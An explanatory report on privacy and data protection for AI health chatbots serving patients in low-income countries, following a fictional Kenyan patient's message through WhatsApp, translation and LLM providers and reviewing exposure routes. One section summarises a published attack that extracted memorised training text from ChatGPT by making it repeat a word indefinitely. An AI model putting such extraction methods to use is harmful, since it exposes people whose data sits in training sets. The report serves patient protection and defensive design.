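# Privacy and data protection for patient-facing AI in low-income settings: consent, local hosting and health-data law

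## What happens to a patient's message when an AI health service answers it?

In many low- and middle-income countries, patients can now text a question to a health programme and get an answer that a large language model (LLM) wrote or helped to write. An LLM is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to questions put in ordinary language. The patient needs only a phone to send an SMS or WhatsApp message about a fever, a missed pill or a pain in pregnancy, and the reply often arrives within minutes. Her message usually passes through computers belonging to several organisations, some of them abroad, and most of those organisations keep a copy for a while. Data protection in this field largely concerns who can read those copies, how long they are kept, which country they are in and who is legally responsible for them.

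Programmes build AI health services partly because care is hard to reach. In Stanford's interview *Gen AI's potential to transform global medical care*, Eleni Linos, who directs the university's Center for Digital Health, cites long journeys to clinics, prohibitive costs and a shortage of trained staff. Her example of scale is PROMPTS, an SMS service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya that reached more than 500,000 users in 2024. Another reason is stigma. *Lessons from the Frontier* (Djimeu Wouabe, Handigol and Vickers, 2025) reviews four health chatbot pilots in Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. Most users of Nena, the Kenyan pilot's chatbot for sexual and reproductive health, valued it as a confidential and non-judgemental source. People tell such a service things they might not tell a nurse, which is much of its value but also makes its records very sensitive.

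Linos argues that how good a health chatbot needs to be depends on what other care the patient can get. A patient with an excellent doctor nearby can reasonably demand more of it than one who faces a nine-month wait. This argument about the quality of advice applies only partly to privacy. A woman with no clinic nearby may accept some risk of disclosure in return for an answer, but her distance from a clinic doesn't justify making an unnecessary copy of her message. It is also not always clear that the chatbot replaces other care. Nena sent 1,119 referrals to a local clinic, and the pilot team could not determine whether any user had taken one up.

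### A message from a shared phone

In this fictional example, Neema is pregnant and lives in a village in rural Kenya, hours from the nearest hospital. She shares a phone with her husband. One evening she writes in Swahili to a maternal health programme's chatbot: *Nina mimba, nina virusi vya Ukimwi, na ninatokwa na damu. Nifanye nini?* ("I am pregnant, I have HIV, and I am bleeding. What should I do?") Bleeding in pregnancy can be an emergency, so the service needs to protect her privacy without losing or delaying her message.

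The first copy of the message is on the phone, where it stays in the thread with the reply until someone deletes it. Encrypting the message after it leaves the phone does not stop a husband from reading it there. If Neema has not told her husband that she has HIV, this may be the copy that matters most to her. The reply can add to the risk, for instance if the word "HIV" appears in a notification on the locked screen.

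An SMS travels from the phone through the telephone operator's equipment as readable text, and a messaging company often carries it from the operator to the programme. A WhatsApp message crosses the same mobile network encrypted, so the operator can see that data was sent but can't read what Neema wrote. The message then reaches computers belonging to Meta, which owns WhatsApp.

The message then reaches the programme's server. Programmes commonly use cloud hosting, which means running their software on rented computers in a data centre that may be in another country. The software stores the message with Neema's phone number so that it can reply, and it may look up her due date or her clinic. What happens then depends on the design. Nena used a decision tree to match each question to a prewritten response, and a system like this need not send anything to an outside model. EmpatIA, the Peruvian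 pilot, drew its answers from material curated by a healthcare team. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages and sends them to the LLM with the question. Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues point out that some chatbots also use what the user said earlier, such as where she lives. The text that leaves the programme's server can therefore contain much more about Neema than the message she just typed.

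If a patient writes in Swahili and the model handles it badly, the programme may first send her message to a translation service, which adds another company to the chain. A voice note would also need a speech-to-text service. The programme's server then sends the text to the LLM provider through an API, a connection that lets one organisation's software send text to another's model and get an answer back. Encryption protects the text on the way there, but in an ordinary commercial service the provider's computers need readable text to produce an answer. The contract and account settings determine how long the provider keeps a copy.

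A message like Neema's should also reach a person. PROMPTS flags high-risk cases for immediate follow-up by staff. A nurse on the helpdesk opens the thread, reads the earlier messages and may telephone, in which case the husband may answer. WhatsApp's Business Messaging Policy requires organisations that automate their replies to offer a prompt route to further help. An email address or a web form meets this requirement, but neither is adequate for a woman who is bleeding.

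The last step is analytics. Managers and health ministries want to know what patients ask about, and aggregate figures from a chatbot can show them where an information campaign would help. A count of questions about bleeding across a whole county identifies nobody, but breaking it down by village, month and HIV status might well identify Neema.

### Where WhatsApp's encryption ends

Organisations that message people at scale on WhatsApp use the Cloud API, a service run by Meta. Meta's *Data Privacy & Security* documentation, updated in June 2026, describes how the service handles messages. Neema's phone agrees on encryption keys with the Cloud API, which acts on the health programme's behalf, rather than with the programme's own server. Her message travels encrypted to the Cloud API, which decrypts it and forwards it to the programme. The Cloud API also receives the programme's reply and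 encrypts it for her phone. Meta manages the keys throughout. Many patients will instead assume that a chat with a health programme is end-to-end encrypted like one between two private users, where only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys.

WhatsApp tells users that it does not consider a chat end-to-end encrypted if the business stores its messages with Meta, and a blue notice in the chat leads to an explanation. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp Privacy Review*, hosting on Meta's servers in effect removes this protection. Meta promises to use the messages only on behalf of the business and at its instruction, and not to use them automatically for advertising. The business may use the messages it receives for its own marketing, including on Facebook.

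Cardozo (2020), writing for WhatsApp in *Making It Easier to Manage Business Conversations on WhatsApp*, explained that a chat stayed end-to-end encrypted if the business ran the WhatsApp software on its own machines, but not if a vendor ran it, even if that vendor was Facebook. Businesses can no longer host the software themselves. The last self-hosted version expired on 23 October 2025, according to Meta's *On-Premises API sunset*, which directs businesses to the Cloud API. Chats that a nurse answers by hand in the WhatsApp Business app are still end-to-end encrypted under WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, but a nurse cannot answer half a million women by hand.

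Meta keeps messages in the Cloud API for at most 30 days, for example so that it can resend them. It deletes the identifiers of sender and recipient within 30 days of a message's last status update, unless directed otherwise. Meta mentions only its own data centres as the storage location and names no country. *Data privacy*, documentation from the messaging company Infobip, gives the United States as the default storage location.

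A programme can choose where Meta stores message content by turning on an option described in Meta's *Local storage*. Content may still be held in Meta data centres anywhere in the world for up to 60 minutes while the Cloud API processes it. Meta then deletes it everywhere except in the chosen country or region. Meta's *Register a business phone number*, updated in October 2026, lists 14 choices, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. Neema's programme could therefore move the stored copy from one foreign country to another, but not to Kenya. The setting does not change where messages are decrypted or what the translation service or the LLM provider holds. If the programme uses WhatsApp's contact book, phone numbers that patients share through the contact button also stay in Meta's data centres, whatever the setting.

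Meta's stricter *No Storage* setting keeps message content in its data centres for no more than an hour and never puts it in longer-term storage, but it makes delivery less reliable. The Cloud API normally keeps trying for up to seven days to deliver an incoming message to a server that is down. With No Storage, it stops after an hour and the message is permanently lost. A programme with a dependable server might accept that risk, but one whose server sometimes goes down overnight should consider the patients whose messages could be lost before it switches the option on.

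The choice of AI supplier also affects what Meta can do with patients' messages. According to WhatsApp, if a programme lets Meta's AI help with replies, Meta receives the chats to improve that AI, and the chat carries a label disclosing this. Since 15 January 2026, businesses may not share WhatsApp data with outside AI companies for training, even in anonymous form, although they may fine-tune a private model for internal use, as Republic World (2025) reported when WhatsApp announced the change. The rule protects patients from one kind of reuse but does not stop Meta from using chats to improve its own AI.

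The table shows each step in the path of Neema's message. Only the figures in the Cloud API row apply to every programme on WhatsApp. The other rows depend on each programme's contracts and settings, and a programme that cannot fill in those rows for its own service does not know where its patients' messages are.

| Step | Who can read a copy | For how long | In which country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handset | Neema, her husband, anyone who picks up the phone | Until someone deletes the thread | Kenya |
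| Telephone network, if she uses SMS | The operator and any messaging company in between | Set by company policy and national law | Kenya, and possibly the messaging company's country |
| Telephone network, if she uses WhatsApp | Nobody: the text is encrypted | No readable copy | None |
| WhatsApp Cloud API | Meta | Up to 30 days; up to 1 hour with No Storage | By default the United States; with local storage, anywhere for up to 60 minutes, then the chosen country (Kenya is not on offer) |
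| Programme's server | Programme staff with access; potentially the hosting company | As long as the programme decides | Wherever the programme rents or owns its computers |
| Translation service | The translation provider | Set by contract and settings | Often abroad |
| LLM | The LLM provider | Set by contract and settings | Often abroad |
| Human helpdesk | Nurses, other agents and their supervisors | As long as the programme keeps the case record | Usually Kenya |
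| Analytics or ministry dashboard | Managers, officials and sometimes funders, who should see counts and not messages | Often years | Kenya, or wherever the dashboard's host is |

### The legal terms, applied to Neema

Personal health data means information about the health or care of a person who is or can be identified. Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) defines health data to include a person's past, present or future state of health and any data that link the person to a specific health service. Neema did not sign her message, but it came with her phone number, which is enough to identify her. Under the Act's definition, the fact that her number is in contact with a maternal health service is already health data, even if nobody reads the part about HIV.

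The controller is the person or body that decides why and how personal data are used, and it carries the main legal duties. In this case the controller is the programme, perhaps jointly with the health ministry if the two designed the service together. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Meta describes itself as a processor when it runs the Cloud API. The hosting company, the translation service and the LLM provider are also processors as long as they use Neema's words only to serve the programme. A supplier that used them to improve its own products would look more like a controller, because it would be serving its own purpose. Although the programme formally instructs its processors, in practice it accepts their standard terms. Kenya's regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), acknowledges in its *Guidance Note on the Processing of Health Data*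 (2023) that cloud companies set the conditions and health institutions have very little power over them.

Every use of the data needs a legal ground that permits it, called a lawful basis. Consent is the best known, but the ODPC also lists performance of a contract, legal obligation, the vital interests of the patient, the legitimate interests of healthcare providers, the public interest, and research and similar purposes. A single message may need more than one basis. The programme could plausibly rely on vital interests to answer a woman who is bleeding, but it could hardly rely on them to keep her message and use it two years later to test a new version of the chatbot.

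A cross-border transfer means sending personal data to another country or making them accessible from there. Neema's message crosses a border when it reaches a Meta data centre abroad, and again if the LLM provider's computers are outside Kenya. Even if the programme kept everything in Nairobi, letting an engineer in London open the records would count as a transfer. The Act allows transfers only with proof of adequate safeguards or the person's consent, and it also applies to organisations outside Kenya that process the data of people in the country.

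### Programme chatbots, health workers' tools and consumer chatbots

Everything so far concerns a programme's own chatbot, where an identifiable organisation chose the suppliers and can be held accountable for them. WhatsApp's rules favour this arrangement. The law firm TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law* explains that the terms now bar businesses whose main service is an AI assistant but permit AI that supports another main service. A maternal health programme with nurses behind it should be allowed, while a start-up that offers only a health chatbot may not be. The European Commission concluded in June 2026 that it had to impose interim measures against the policy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access*. That case concerns the European market, so a Kenyan developer would be unwise to count on it.

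With a tool for health workers, Neema might never use the software herself. She talks to a nurse or a community health worker, a trained local person who is often not a licensed clinician, and the worker consults the model about her. She may not know that a model is involved. Some designs mix the two arrangements. In the South African study *Breaking barriers* (2026), 130 adults discussed HIV prevention with an LLM on study phones, and health workers reviewed a sample of the conversations together with summaries the model had written. The researchers gave each participant a fake name and told them not to reveal their real name, date of birth or address. Even so, the published example summary includes a man's age band, sexual orientation, first language, unemployment, number of current partners, irregular condom use and low sex drive. A working clinic could not use fake names so freely, because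 it has to find the patient again.

A general consumer chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, has no health programme behind it. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, which accounts for 93% of Meta's African AI prompts, according to *Meta's New AI Business Tools Skip WhatsApp* (Whitehead, 2026). It could appear right next to the health service in Neema's list of chats. If she picks Meta AI, no nurse will see that she is bleeding, and Meta receives her message on its own account, not as a processor for anyone else. WhatsApp advises people to send Meta AI only what they are comfortable with it remembering.

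## How can patient conversations be exposed?

A company's contractors may read a patient's messages, a court may order the company to keep them, a search engine may list them, or a thief may copy them. Some of these routes have exposed real conversations, while researchers have demonstrated others only in experiments. The risk depends largely on whether the patient used a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT or a programme's own service, which may send her words to the same company's model through an API but under different terms.

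### Provider logs and the people who read them

An LLM provider usually logs the text it receives and the answers it returns. These logs help engineers find faults and improve later models. One way to improve models is to pay people to read real conversations and rate the replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for this work. The contractors can see whole conversations, but not the ChatGPT username. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

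The exposure is well documented, although there is no known case of a reviewer recognising a patient and harming her. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over the practice, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI will probably respond as it already has in another privacy case, where it argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

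Users often assume more protection than they have. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general chatbots for mental health support. Participants mistakenly believed that HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, protected these chats as it protects what they tell a licensed therapist. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, point out that HIPAA generally binds only certain healthcare bodies and their business partners. They warn that companies not covered by the law could reuse health conversations for advertising or pass them to data brokers, though they document no case of this.

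Health-specific apps are not necessarily clearer about privacy. Yener, Chen and colleagues (*Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, 2025) tested 12 health chatbot apps available in the United States. At sign-up, half showed no privacy policy and only two let users refuse data sharing.

A programme that connects through an API usually gets better terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data, and it normally removes API text from its logs after 30 days, so Neema's message should not be used for training. The message loses that protection if a nurse pastes it into her personal ChatGPT account for a second opinion.

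### Court orders that override deletion

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, as part of a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other news organisations. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order made no exception for medical questions, even though the lawsuit did not concern health.

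OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) states that the New York court's order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as organisations using the API without a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the prompts or answers. A health programme could have read its contract correctly and promised patients deletion after 30 days, but the order would have made it break that promise unless the contract forbade retention altogether.

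OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. Under the parties' agreement, it continued to hold what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A deleted message from Nairobi could therefore remain in storage. OpenAI says that what remains is limited user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small, audited legal and security team can open it.

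The news organisations also wanted to examine the conversations themselves. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 a district court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, and that the company keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI had drawn the sample at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample excluded API and business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An output can reveal almost as much as a question, since a reader could infer most of what a patient asked from a reply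 about HIV medicine in the third trimester.

Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, reports an allegation that the 20 million chats in the ChatGPT copyright lawsuit contained so many redactions that the court called them unusable. This de-identification presumably protected the people who wrote the chats. No patient is known to have been harmed through the litigation.

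A narrower order could be much more dangerous to an individual, because a prosecutor or an estranged husband's lawyer may be looking for one woman's messages, while lawyers in a copyright case are looking for newspaper articles. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warned that chats about health concerns could become evidence in this way.

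### Shared chats in search results

ChatGPT lets users share a conversation through a link, and anyone with the link can read it. In 2025, the sharing window also had a checkbox that let search engines list the conversation. That July, Chris Stokel-Walker reported in *Fast Company* that Google's results included nearly 4,500 shared conversations, some about intimate matters. OpenAI soon withdrew the option.

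In August 2025, *Forbes* reported a larger exposure at Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok's share button published a conversation on a web page that search engines could find, without warning the user. Google had indexed more than 370,000 of these chats, and some contained medical and psychological questions. Anyone with a browser could read them, not just contractors as at OpenAI, and a user who had typed her own name had no protection.

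A WhatsApp chat does not create a public web page, so Neema's chat with the programme would not appear in Google by this route. However, a programme could still expose chats this way if its website gave each one an unprotected web address or its helpdesk shared transcripts through open links. Machine translation websites have exposed text similarly.

### A model that repeats its training data

If a company trains a model on patients' messages, the model may later reproduce parts of them for someone else. While learning to predict the next piece of text, a model can memorise some passages word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted memorised text from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat a single word forever. After many repetitions it sometimes produced other text, which they compared with a large collection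 of web pages to identify memorised passages. For about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing real people's contact details.

Those passages came from the public internet, not private chats. The experiment showed that a commercial model could leak its training text, but no patient's conversation with a health chatbot is known to have leaked this way. Kwesi and colleagues cite further studies in which carefully chosen prompts made models reveal identifying details.

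The risk is greatest when a programme trains a model itself. A maternal health programme might well want to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts, such as its helpdesk's best answers. WhatsApp's rules allow this for a private model. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning significantly increased both the memorisation of personal information and the model's vulnerability to attacks that extract it. The paper also cites a method that markedly reduced leakage while preserving performance. The method removes personal details before training, adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence, and filters the model's answers afterwards. A programme that only sends questions to a provider that doesn't train on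 them largely avoids this risk.

### Stored chat memory

ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. If a woman asks about an infection, ChatGPT may mention it weeks later, perhaps while a relative is using her phone. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) measured how much health information people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan put into ChatGPT, and how much of it the memory feature kept.

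The researchers recruited 1,057 people through Clickworker, an online task platform. Of these, 456 lived in India and about 200 in each of the other countries. In February 2026 each participant donated their complete ChatGPT history, and together the histories contained 179,057 conversations and more than a million prompts. Software first removed names, places and phone numbers. The researchers then used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model run offline, to sort the conversations by type of health information and score each one's privacy risk from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers checked 200 cases by hand and judged the model right in 94% of them. The researchers analysed memory entries in the same way.

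| | Conversations | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Number analysed | 179,057 | 7,051 |
| People they came from | 1,057 | 766 |
| Classified as containing personal health information | 21.31% | 41.11% |
| Scored 4 or 5 for privacy risk | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health disclosures | 16.02% | 4.31% |
| Named hospital, clinic or doctor, as a share of health disclosures | 8.57% | 6.45% |
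| Stigmatised condition, as a share of health disclosures | 8.13% | 4.66% |

The figures for conversations are more useful. About one conversation in five contained something about the user's health, and roughly 6,500 conversations fell into the two highest risk bands. Stigmatised conditions, which include mental health, reproductive health, HIV and substance use, made up 10% of health disclosures in Nigeria, the largest share of the four countries.

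The risk score measures how sensitive a conversation looks, not whether anyone could identify its author. A conversation scored 4 if it named a clinic or doctor, and 5 if it contained a patient number or a stigmatised condition. The instructions also told the model to treat any symptom as the user's own unless she said otherwise, so a mother asking about her child's fever could count as disclosing her own illness. The software had already removed many names and places, and the analysis did not work in Nigerian languages such as Hausa, both of which lower the count.

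Zaman and Hoque argue that memory increases the danger by turning passing symptoms into permanent traits. Their examples partly support this. One entry recorded a user's outpatient treatment for opioid addiction as a lasting fact about that person. But their totals do not support it, because the share of high-risk entries was almost identical in memory and in the conversations, and symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller part of the health disclosures in memory. The 41% figure is also doubtful. The model classified 2,899 memory entries as health disclosures, but only 1,291 entries of any kind scored above 1, the score for text with no personal health information. At least 1,608 entries therefore received contradictory labels.

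The researchers' best argument is that a person's age, town, job and diagnosis may each look harmless in a separate entry but identify her when read together. They did not test this because they scored entries one at a time.

The finding on control is stronger. ChatGPT saved about 95% of the memories without an explicit request, such as "remember this", in the message just before. The software used to detect these requests may have missed some unusual wordings, but probably too few to change the finding. OpenAI told users on its help page that they were in control of what ChatGPT remembered, although an earlier version of the page also said that ChatGPT might save details unprompted. By September 2026 OpenAI had changed the default to a memory summary that does not show individual entries. Users can switch back to the old system, but the data export no longer seems to contain the entries,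 so outsiders would find it hard to repeat the study.

Zaman and Hoque found that data was stored but did not report a leak. Their participants could export their own data, and two-thirds were men, so they don't represent Neema well. But her programme's chatbot may also store details about her. If it keeps her due date, clinic and HIV status to give better answers, it has built the same kind of profile, linked to her phone number.

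### The sale of a failed company's chats

When a company goes bankrupt, its users' conversations can be among the assets sold to repay creditors. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two US attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

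The Character.AI case shows that a buyer can be paying partly for users' intimate conversations, although Character.AI was not a health service and there is no known misuse of the chats by a new owner so far. A small health start-up that depends on grants could fail in the same way, and the messages of patients who trusted a local clinic's partner might end up with a company they had never heard of. A programme can reduce this risk by deleting old conversations while it still has staff to do it.

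### Theft from a health platform

The best-documented case in Kenya is the October 2025 breach of M-TIBA, which did not involve AI. M-TIBA is a digital wallet that people use to save and pay for healthcare, and its operator, CarePay, also handles insurance claims. Attackers broke into a healthcare provider's device, stole its login details and used them to get into the M-TIBA platform. According to TechCabal's *Breach hit 5 million Kenyans’ health data. M-Tiba detected 10 days later* (2025), which draws on CarePay's report to insurers, the intrusion ran from 17 to 25 October and CarePay discovered it on 27 October.

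CarePay put the loss at about 4.8 million records relating to beneficiaries and claims. The headline gives the figure as five million Kenyans, but one person can have several claims, so the number of people is less certain. A group calling itself Kazu said it had taken more than 17 million files, or 2.15 terabytes, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom-backed M-Tiba hit by massive data breach exposing patient records* (2025). It posted a 2-gigabyte sample on Telegram that appeared to contain names, national ID numbers, phone contacts and some diagnoses. CarePay confirmed that the stolen data included lab results, prescriptions and discharge summaries. Some of those affected were children.

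By 12 November, more than two weeks after the M-Tiba data theft was discovered, neither CarePay nor the insurers had notified patients. Kenyan law requires prompt notice to the regulator and to the people affected when a breach puts them at risk (The Star, *ODPC probes possible M-Tiba data breach*, 2025). CarePay said it was only the data processor and had informed the insurers, who were the data controllers and would tell patients. Four employees at two insurance companies said they had learned of the theft from the media.

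The ODPC said on 29 October that it knew of the incident from media reports. By CarePay's own dates, the 72-hour limit for reporting a breach ran until the afternoon of 30 October, so the ODPC's statement does not prove that CarePay missed the deadline. The ODPC later received the breach report and opened an investigation.

A chatbot programme has the same weak point, because nurses on its helpdesk need logins that open patients' threads. Someone who steals one of those logins can read the threads without attacking the model or the encryption. Moving the model to a server in Nairobi would not prevent this. Limiting each nurse's access to the cases she handles would help more, as would an alarm that goes off when an account starts downloading thousands of records.

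### Why a leak does more harm in a small community

Suppose Neema's programme removes her name and phone number before it shares a record, leaving only her village, her pregnancy and her HIV status. If 20 of the village's 1,000 people are pregnant, and one pregnant woman in 20 has HIV, the expected number of people who fit the record is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1. In a city of a million with the same rates, it would be 1,000. In the village, the same details would therefore identify her almost as well as her name would.

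A neighbour can also identify a patient without special software. She knows who is pregnant, who travels to the distant clinic and whose husband works away, and each of these facts helps narrow down who the patient could be. Outsiders could use LLMs, which inferred people's location, income and gender from apparently innocent text with high accuracy in research cited by Zhong and colleagues. A dialect word or the name of a market might be enough to show where a message came from. Liu and Liu add that combining chats with other data about the same person makes ordinary de-identification less effective.

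Exposure of private information can lead to violence, prosecution or the loss of a job or home. In South Africa, a mob killed Gugu Dlamini in December 1998, soon after she said publicly that she had HIV. In Nebraska, police used a warrant to obtain Facebook messages from Meta in which Jessica Burgess and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills. Burgess went to prison in 2023. *All This Terror Because of a Photo* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) documents how security forces in several countries in the Middle East and North Africa used private chats and photos to prosecute lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Some people outed online lost their jobs, suffered violence from their families or had to leave their homes.

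Criminals have also used stolen health records to blackmail patients. A hacker copied the therapy notes of thousands of patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 patients received threats to publish their notes unless they paid. A Finnish court convicted the hacker in 2024.

None of these harms came from an AI health service, and no publicly documented leak from one has led to violence, eviction or prosecution. This is only weak reassurance, because patient-facing LLM services are new and a woman whose landlord evicts her may never learn how he found out about her health.

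### What research has neglected

Published research is of little help in estimating how often such leaks happen. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 464 studies, published between January 2022 and July 2025, that used real patient information with LLMs. In 178 of them (38%), the researchers did not report whether they had taken effective measures to protect it. In 188, they did not report where the model ran, and in another 57 the reviewers could not tell from the description, so for more than half of the studies a reader cannot determine whether patients' information left the hospital. Some researchers may have protected the data without reporting it.

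The studies also mostly cover settings unlike Neema's. Most looked back at existing records, and 81% used data from a single clinical site. Only 20 of the 464 focused mainly on communicating with patients. One had a first author based in Africa, in Burkina Faso, compared with 153 from the United States. These numbers somewhat understate African work, because the review excluded preprints and anything not in English, and an African hospital's data could appear under a foreign first author. Even so, research on diagnosing from old hospital files is of limited use for understanding an SMS helpdesk or a phone that a couple shares.

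### The routes ranked by evidence

The list below ranks routes by the strength of the evidence that outsiders have used them to obtain real health information, not by how likely they are to affect a particular patient.

| Rank | Route | Evidence of exposure | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theft from a health platform | Thieves took 4.8 million M-TIBA records and posted a sample | Observed: blackmail of patients after the Vastaamo theft |
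| 2 | Shared chats in search results | Google listed hundreds of thousands of chats, some with medical questions | Confidentiality lost; no further harm to a patient known |
| 3 | Human review of provider logs | Contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, some with sensitive details | Confidentiality lost; no further harm to a patient known |
| 4 | Court orders | OpenAI had to keep deleted chats and produce de-identified ones | Observed with Facebook messages about an abortion; not known for AI health chats |
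| 5 | Sale of a failed company | A buyer won Character.AI's platform and most user data, subject to court approval | None known |
| 6 | Repetition of training data | Researchers extracted personal details that came from public web pages | Only shown to be possible for patients' chats |
| 7 | Stored chat memory | ChatGPT stored health details, mostly without an explicit request | Only shown to be possible |

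For a patient who asks ChatGPT directly, the second and third routes matter most because they have already affected users like her. A programme that uses an API that neither trains on conversations nor retains them removes most of the third route and much of the fourth on the model provider's side. The programme's own database of names, numbers and conversations can still be stolen, and it is the part of the service that the programme controls most.

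## Does machine translation add risk, and can names be removed first?

If a programme uses an outside translation service, another company receives its patients' messages. The programme can try to remove names and other identifying details before the text leaves its server. But the tools for this miss more in African and South Asian languages than in English, and people may still recognise a patient after her name is removed.

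### Why services translate messages

Most African languages have little text online for LLMs to learn from. English accounts for about half of all websites, according to Context's *Lack of African language AI tools deepens digital divide*. *AfrIFact* (2026) reports that MADLAD, a large collection of web pages, holds 2,400 megabytes of text in Swahili, 630 in Hausa and 5 in Wolof, which about five million people speak. A model may therefore give better answers in English, so many services translate the patient's question into English, query the model and translate the answer back.

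The translation company then receives both the question and the answer. The LLM provider's agreement to keep no data does not bind the translation company, which has its own contract and logs.

Even if a patient never says her name in a voice note, or it is deleted from the transcript, her voice on the recording may still identify her. Names are also harder to find in transcribed speech. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional conversations in 11 languages, including Hindi but no language from sub-Saharan Africa. They turned the conversations into speech with software and transcribed them with Whisper, a speech-recognition model. Tools found identifying details less reliably in these transcripts than in the written versions. A real voice note with a baby crying in the background would probably be harder still. Because Whisper is open-weight, a programme can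 run it on its own server and delete the recording once it has the transcript.

### The Translate.com exposure and today's terms

In September 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that anyone could find text that employees of the oil company Statoil had typed into Translate.com, a free translation website. The text included contracts and dismissal letters. The translation-industry news site Slator ran its own searches and found other people's full names, email addresses and phone numbers, as well as a physician's emails to a drug company about tax. Neither NRK nor Slator is known to have found a patient's medical question.

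Translate.com had deliberately made submitted texts public so that volunteers could improve the machine's translations, and search engines had indexed some of them. The company told Quartz that it had stopped using volunteers in 2015 and that its separate business service was private. It also pointed to a notice on its homepage that it sent all translations to its community. Statoil asked for its documents to be removed on 31 August, but NRK could still find them on 3 September.

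Paid translation APIs usually have much stricter terms than free websites, but they differ between companies. In 2025 Google promised to use text sent to its Cloud Translation API only to provide the service, and Microsoft said it did not store text sent to Azure Translator for ordinary translation. Amazon's terms let the company store text sent to Amazon Translate and use it to improve its AI services unless the customer opted out. Companies can change these terms, so a programme should check the current version and keep a dated copy. It should also tell its nurses not to paste messages into a free translation website when the paid service is down.

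### Which comes first, translation or name removal?

De-identification tools generally work best in English. If the programme translates first and removes names afterwards, it can use an English tool, but this protects the names only from the LLM provider, because the translation company has already received them. Removing names first protects them from both companies, but requires a tool that works in Swahili, Hausa or the mixture of Swahili and English that many Kenyans write.

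Translating first does not make the text fully English either, because "Neema" and the names of her village and clinic stay the same. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, to find identifying details in English hospital notes with American names, addresses and phone numbers. It found 99% of them. When the researchers replaced these details with Hindi-style ones, it found 80%, and with Bengali-style ones 75%, although the rest of each note was still in English.

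Neema's phone number is easy to remove because it reaches the programme in a separate field from the text of her message. The server can replace it with a random code before sending anything out, without using a language tool. Identifying details that patients type in their messages are harder to remove.

### How much the tools miss

The most important measure for privacy is recall, the share of identifying details that a tool finds, because any names it misses stay in the text. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are identifying. A tool with low precision removes words that the model may need. Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

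OpenAI's free de-identification model, Privacy Filter, is small enough to run on a laptop. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on invented text in many languages and on short sentences in which a phrase such as "my home number is" comes just before the personal detail. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, compared GPT-4o alone with their own tool, RECAP, which combines GPT-4o with written rules for patterns such as national ID numbers. They counted a detail as found only if the tool marked exactly the right characters, which lowers their scores.

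| Tool and text | Tested by | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter, general text | de Bourcy and colleagues | 0.965 | 0.889 | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.801 |
| Privacy Filter, short sentences with a clue | de Bourcy and colleagues | 0.956 | 0.790 | 0.741 | 0.759 | Not reported |
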